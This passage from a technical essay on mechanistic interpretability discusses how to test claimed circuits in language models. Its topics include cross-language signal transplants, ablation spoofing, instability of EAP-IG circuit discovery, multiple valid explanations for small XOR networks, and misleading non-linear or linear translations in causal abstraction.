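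Experimenters should therefore measure logits or attention scores instead of probabilities, as close as possible to where the two parts combine. They should also repeat the experiment with many operands. A multiplication rule fitted to half of the adjectives should predict the interaction for the other half, which there would be no reason to expect if the model used a lookup table.

Wang and colleagues' formula for the IOI task, which adds the position signal to the token signal, is already a result of this kind, although both signals represent which name to avoid. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) propose a related condition: two directions are independent if moving along one doesn't shift the point at which the other changes the output. They regard this as sufficient but not necessary, since two directions may influence each other while the model corrects for it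 elsewhere.

### Moving a signal between languages

The ACC++ results suggest that a head shared between languages may read partly different signals in each. A transplant would test whether those signals are interchangeable. For the IOI task, it could work like this:

1. Choose a name mover that matters in English, and find the query signal that makes it attend to the second name.
2. Take a Spanish sentence in which the answer is the first name.
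3. Remove the head's own signal there and insert the English one, changing only this head's query.
4. Measure how much attention moves to the second name.

Repeating the transplant from another Spanish sentence shows how large the effect can be, and using a random signal of the same size shows how much attention shifts regardless of what the signal contains.

| | Shared signal | Shared head, different signals | Separate mechanisms |
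|---|---|---|---|
| English signal in the Spanish sentence | attention moves | attention hardly moves | attention hardly moves |
| Spanish signal in the Spanish sentence | attention moves | attention moves | attention hardly moves |
| Head removed in Spanish | performance falls | performance falls | little change |

If $A$ is the amount of attention that moves, one can express the result as a share of the possible effect:

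$$T = \frac{A_{\text{English}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{Spanish}} - A_{\text{random}}}$$

For example, if the values were 0.26 for the English signal, 0.50 for the Spanish one and 0.02 for the random one, $T$ would be 0.24 / 0.48 = 0.5, and the head would be reading partly the same signal in both languages. An intermediate value like this seems likely, because the circuits in mGPT grouped first by the order of the names and then by language.

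A low $T$ wouldn't show whether the signals differ in vocabulary or in grammar. A high $T$ would tell us only about where the head attends, so we would have to test separately what it moves. In the closest existing result, which Makou and colleagues cite, Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) found that Gemma 2B uses much the same circuit for subject–verb agreement in English and Spanish. A direction that represents the subject's number drives the circuit in both languages.

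### New operands and characteristic errors

Researchers can also identify a mechanism using one set of operands, predict its behavior on others, and then test the prediction. Experiments on unseen symbols do this in small models. In a large model, the new operands will usually be words from the training data, but they can still test the explanation if researchers didn't use them to develop it. If the evidence for a name mover comes from English first names that are one token long, the test should include surnames, longer names and names from other languages.

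Wrong answers are often more informative than right ones, since any mechanism that works will give the right answer. In the small algebra models, for example, the head that confused "kc" with "ck" made the mistake predicted by a rule that ignores the order of the symbols. A table of memorised answers would be more likely to fail on rare operands, or to return the answer for a similar operand. But a general rule can also fail on rare operands if the model represents them badly, so those errors alone don't show which mechanism the model uses. Finding the step that failed helps, as in the month questions where Llama added correctly but gave the wrong answer.

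Errors also raise the question of how closely a description should fit the network. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows the "same or different" algorithm except on one pair of inputs, which it wrongly treats as the same. Adding this exception to the algorithm would make the fit perfect. They suggest that the simpler algorithm may still explain more, because it lets us say that the network *misrepresents* that pair, and it may predict other cases better. This is reasonable as long as exceptions are rare.

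Geiger and colleagues add that a good explanation should often predict what a system will do after further training. Researchers could apply this to antonyms by fine-tuning a model to give wrong opposites for twenty adjectives, which nobody seems to have done. If the model uses a shared operation to produce opposites, it should then get many other adjectives wrong too, but if it stores each opposite separately, the errors should mostly be limited to those twenty.

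### Length at equal accuracy

A general description should be shorter than a list of the same accuracy. To test this, one can add exceptions to the general description until it is as accurate as the list, then compare their lengths. Compact proofs allow a similar comparison, based on how much computation a guarantee requires.

Suppose that a model gives opposites for 1,000 adjectives, choosing each answer from about 1,000 words. Specifying one word out of 1,000 takes about 10 bits, so the full list takes 10,000 bits if the order of the adjectives is fixed. Suppose also that the rule takes 500 bits. An exception takes about 20 bits, 10 to identify the adjective and 10 to give the answer. With $e$ exceptions, the rule is shorter if

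$$500 + 20e < 10{,}000$$

which holds for up to 474 exceptions. A rule that is right for only 60% of the adjectives would therefore still be worth having.

The problem with the 500-bit figure is that "Give the opposite" is short in English only because the reader already knows the opposites of a thousand adjectives. An accurate count has to use a description of what the model does, such as a matrix that turns the vector for each adjective into the vector for its opposite. That matrix could be larger than the table of opposites. The count also has to include the translation between the model's vectors and the terms of the description, because a complicated translation could contain the table itself.

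Geiger and colleagues cite evidence that people and neural networks both tend to learn in ways that compress their data, and that networks become able to generalise as general methods gradually replace memorised answers. A short description may therefore resemble what training produced, as well as being convenient. Small lists can still survive training, however, as the last-digit table for addition shows.

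### How ablation can mislead

All of these tests replace something inside the model, and the replacement can itself cause damage. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish *deletion*, which removes information, from *spoofing*, which inserts misleading information. If experimenters replace a head's output about Mary with its output about Alice, the model loses information about Mary and also gets misleading information about Alice. To reduce spoofing, Li and Janson replace the output with whichever constant harms performance least. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, this replacement did 11% as much damage for a typical head or MLP layer as setting the output to zero, and 33% as much as using its average.

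Most of these components' apparent importance under the older methods therefore came from spoofing. But the best constant, like an average, can preserve an operation such as "give the opposite" if every text in the test calls for that operation. Experimenters can avoid this by choosing the constant using texts from a mixture of tasks.

*CircuitKIT* shows how much the assessment of a circuit can depend on what replaces the rest of the model. It reports tests of twelve circuits, two for each of six model families. Under patching, all twelve reproduced the models' behaviour well, scoring at least 0.91. When everything outside the circuit was set to zero instead, the Gemma circuits appeared to fail.

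Other heads can also take over after an ablation, as the backup name movers do. Makou and colleagues cite a theoretical result that, under certain assumptions, training spreads predictive power over several components, so the rest can make up for the loss of one. In a crossed swap, this compensation might not begin until the second change, and could then look like an interaction. Freezing the attention of the other heads, as Kamath and colleagues did, helps to separate compensation from a real interaction.

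### Unstable circuits

Before researchers can test a circuit, they have to find it, and the result may depend on how they look. Patching every connection in a model separately takes too long, so many use a method called EAP-IG, which estimates the effects from gradients. A gradient measures how much the output would respond to a tiny change. If $a_0$ and $a_1$ are a connection's values on the corrupted and the clean text, the method takes $K$ steps from one text to the other and computes roughly

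$$\text{score} = (a_1 - a_0) \cdot \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=0}^{K-1} g_k$$

where $g_k$ is the gradient at step $k$. It averages the scores over many texts and keeps the connections with the largest ones.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured how much a connection's effect varies between texts. Even with exact patching in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation was about half the mean. With a simpler gradient method, it was often larger than the mean.

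They then drew 100 random samples from the same dataset, with replacement, and searched for a circuit in each. Across three models and three tasks, pairs of these circuits had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, which means that two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72. Changing the search method's settings altered the circuits even more. On a task about years in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, two versions of EAP-IG found circuits of 10 and 28 connections, with only 3 in common. Each circuit's answer differed from the full model's on 19% to 20% of the texts.

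This affects any comparison between languages or operands. If circuits from two English samples have an index of 0.56, the same index between an English and a Spanish circuit is not evidence that the languages differ. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average index is above 0.8. They also acknowledge that their measure counts every connection equally, so it could understate the stability of a circuit whose central connections stay the same while peripheral ones change.

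Part of the instability comes from the method. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) weights each gradient by how much the connection's value changes at that step, instead of weighting all steps equally. The resulting circuits overlapped between samples at least as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more. Circuits can also be stable across searches. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports overlaps of 0.8 to 1.0 between three searches in each of four models.

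Better scoring can't remove differences that are really in the model. Wu and colleagues looked for a separate circuit in GPT-2 small for each of 1,000 texts about subject–verb agreement. The circuits fell into two groups according to the wording, with almost no overlap. Méloux and colleagues found that rewording changed circuits less than resampling did, with an average index of 0.80. The two results are compatible, because Méloux and colleagues averaged over whole datasets and didn't reword the agreement task, but they lead to different advice. *CIRCUS* (2026) runs the search with many settings and keeps the connections that recur, which works if the results are noisy versions of one circuit. If each wording has its own circuit, averaging over wordings mixes several mechanisms.

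### Overlap without a shared operation

Even stable circuits can overlap because of the method used to find them. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) compared circuits for six tasks, including addition, IOI and science questions, in five models. Circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56. When EAP-IG and a second method, RelP, were applied to the same task, their circuits had an index of only 0.23. The choice of method therefore made more difference than the choice of task.

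Removing a task's own EAP-IG circuit lowered accuracy by 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit. With RelP, the difference was 5.4 points. Removing most of the circuits lowered accuracy more than removing random sets with the same number of heads and MLP layers, so they would have passed the usual check. Much of the overlap between circuits came from MLP layers that nearly every task uses. When comparing languages, the circuit for an unrelated task, like the one Zhang and colleagues used, is therefore a better baseline than a random set.

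The pattern reversed for single neurons. Each task depended much more on its own neurons than on those of other tasks, but these neurons varied from text to text. Under EAP-IG, neurons that recurred in at least half of the texts made up only 3.9% of a typical text's circuit, compared with 88.6% for heads and MLP layers. An MLP layer contains thousands of neurons, so two texts can use the same layer without having any neurons in common. The size of the units might therefore explain the whole pattern, in which case the results wouldn't show that the shared components are operations and the varying neurons are operands.

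### Several explanations for one network

Even with perfect measurements, more than one explanation might pass the tests. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined this possibility in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to search completely. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. There are many ways to compute XOR, such as "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A".

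They searched in two directions:

- **From circuit to algorithm.** They tried every part of the network on its own and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. On average, each could be read as about 536 different arrangements of logic gates, which makes 45,543 explanations.
- **From algorithm to circuit.** They took two algorithms and looked for neurons that matched their intermediate steps under every intervention. Both algorithms fitted, in a total of 159 ways.

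Most of these explanations were incompatible, because they assigned different steps to the network or put the same step in different places. As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons each, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, but only up to about four gates.

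*CircuitKIT* reports that one search method, applied to a language model on the IOI task, found a circuit that was as faithful as the others but contained none of the heads from the original study. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that even when an algorithm and a network agree under interventions, this may not show where the network represents each variable.

One reply is that uniqueness doesn't matter if an explanation lets us predict and control the network. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable, and compare it to the two standard formulations of classical mechanics, which describe the world differently but make the same predictions. Another reply is to choose the simplest explanation, but they doubt that this is enough, because many candidates were about equally simple and one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different algorithm.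 They prefer stricter requirements, for example that an explanation also account for the parts of the network it leaves out.

The XOR networks are also an unusually hard case, because XOR has only four combinations of inputs, which leaves no new operands on which two explanations could predict different outputs. In a language model, by contrast, the rule "copy what followed last time" and a list of a hundred names predict the same outputs for those names but different outputs for a name outside the list. New operands can therefore rule out many explanations of a language model, although they can't distinguish two general algorithms that give the same output for every input.

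### When any algorithm fits any network

The other objection is to causal abstraction itself. In the 1980s and 1990s, the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that on a loose enough definition, almost any physical object carries out almost any computation, because one can always invent a translation between the object's states and the computation's. Requiring the object and the computation to respond alike to interventions seemed to rule this out.

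Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that a network can match an algorithm under interventions without running it, if the translation between the network's vectors and the algorithm's steps can be arbitrarily complicated. They assume that the network solves the task, that it is large enough to hold the algorithm's steps, that no layer loses information about the input, and that for each possible output, every layer has some vector that leads to it. The translation can then recover the input from a vector, compute the algorithm's answer after an intervention, and select a vector that makes the network give that answer. This means the translation carries out the algorithm, while the network only has to produce the result.

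They also trained such translations on the IOI task. The algorithm had one intermediate step, which recorded whether the names came in the order "A and B … A gave to B" or "A and B … B gave to A". With a flexible non-linear translation, untrained Pythia models matched this algorithm on 100% of the interventions. Two small trained models that couldn't do the task also matched it, though less closely. In Pythia-410M, which began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, the non-linear translation fitted almost perfectly at every stage, including before training, while a linear one came close only at the end.

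Sutter and colleagues say they can't, in general, justify the seemingly obvious remedy of allowing only linear translations, because there is evidence that networks store some information in non-linear ways. Geiger and colleagues accept that the network implements the algorithm in a minimal sense, because the translation allows one to control it, but deny that this explains much. They think an explanation should also let us predict what happens with new inputs. Sutter and colleagues' own results support this reply, since the translations for the IOI task failed on names that hadn't occurred in training.

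*Parasite Features*, by some of the same researchers, shows that linear translations aren't safe either. Suppose that a layer records whether a sentence is about a man ($g = -1$) or a woman ($g = 1$), and separately whether the verb should be singular ($n = -1$) or plural ($n = 1$). The model never uses gender to choose the verb. One can still describe the same vector with the coordinates

$$u = g, \qquad w = n - g$$

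For "the man", $g = n = -1$, so $u = -1$ and $w = 0$. If we replace $u$ with 1, its value for "the woman", and translate back, we get $n = w + u = 1$, and the model writes "are" instead of "is". Gender appears to control the verb only because translating back computes $n$ from $u$.

Sutter and colleagues produced this effect in Pythia-1B with a translation only slightly more flexible than a rotation, and in Llama-3.1-8B with a more plausible feature, the carried 1 in two-digit addition. Patching the carry feature from 18 + 11, which has no carry, into 27 + 64 changed the answer from 91 to 81, the result the school method gives if the carry is left out. But removing the two dimensions involved reduced accuracy on addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other parts of the model could have compensated for the loss, so they also compared the direction that separated sums with and without a carry to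 the direction that changed the answer. The two were at right angles, whereas the corresponding directions for subject-verb number agreement coincided. They could also use the carry feature to change answers by amounts other than 10.

A swap can therefore succeed even when the model never makes the connection the swap suggests. One safeguard is to run the same procedure on an algorithm the model certainly doesn't use, such as choosing the verb by gender, and see how well that fits. Earlier researchers learned to run similar checks on probes, small classifiers trained to read information from a model's activations. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) recounts that many probes seemed to find more information in random vectors than in trained ones until better baselines and simpler probes became common.
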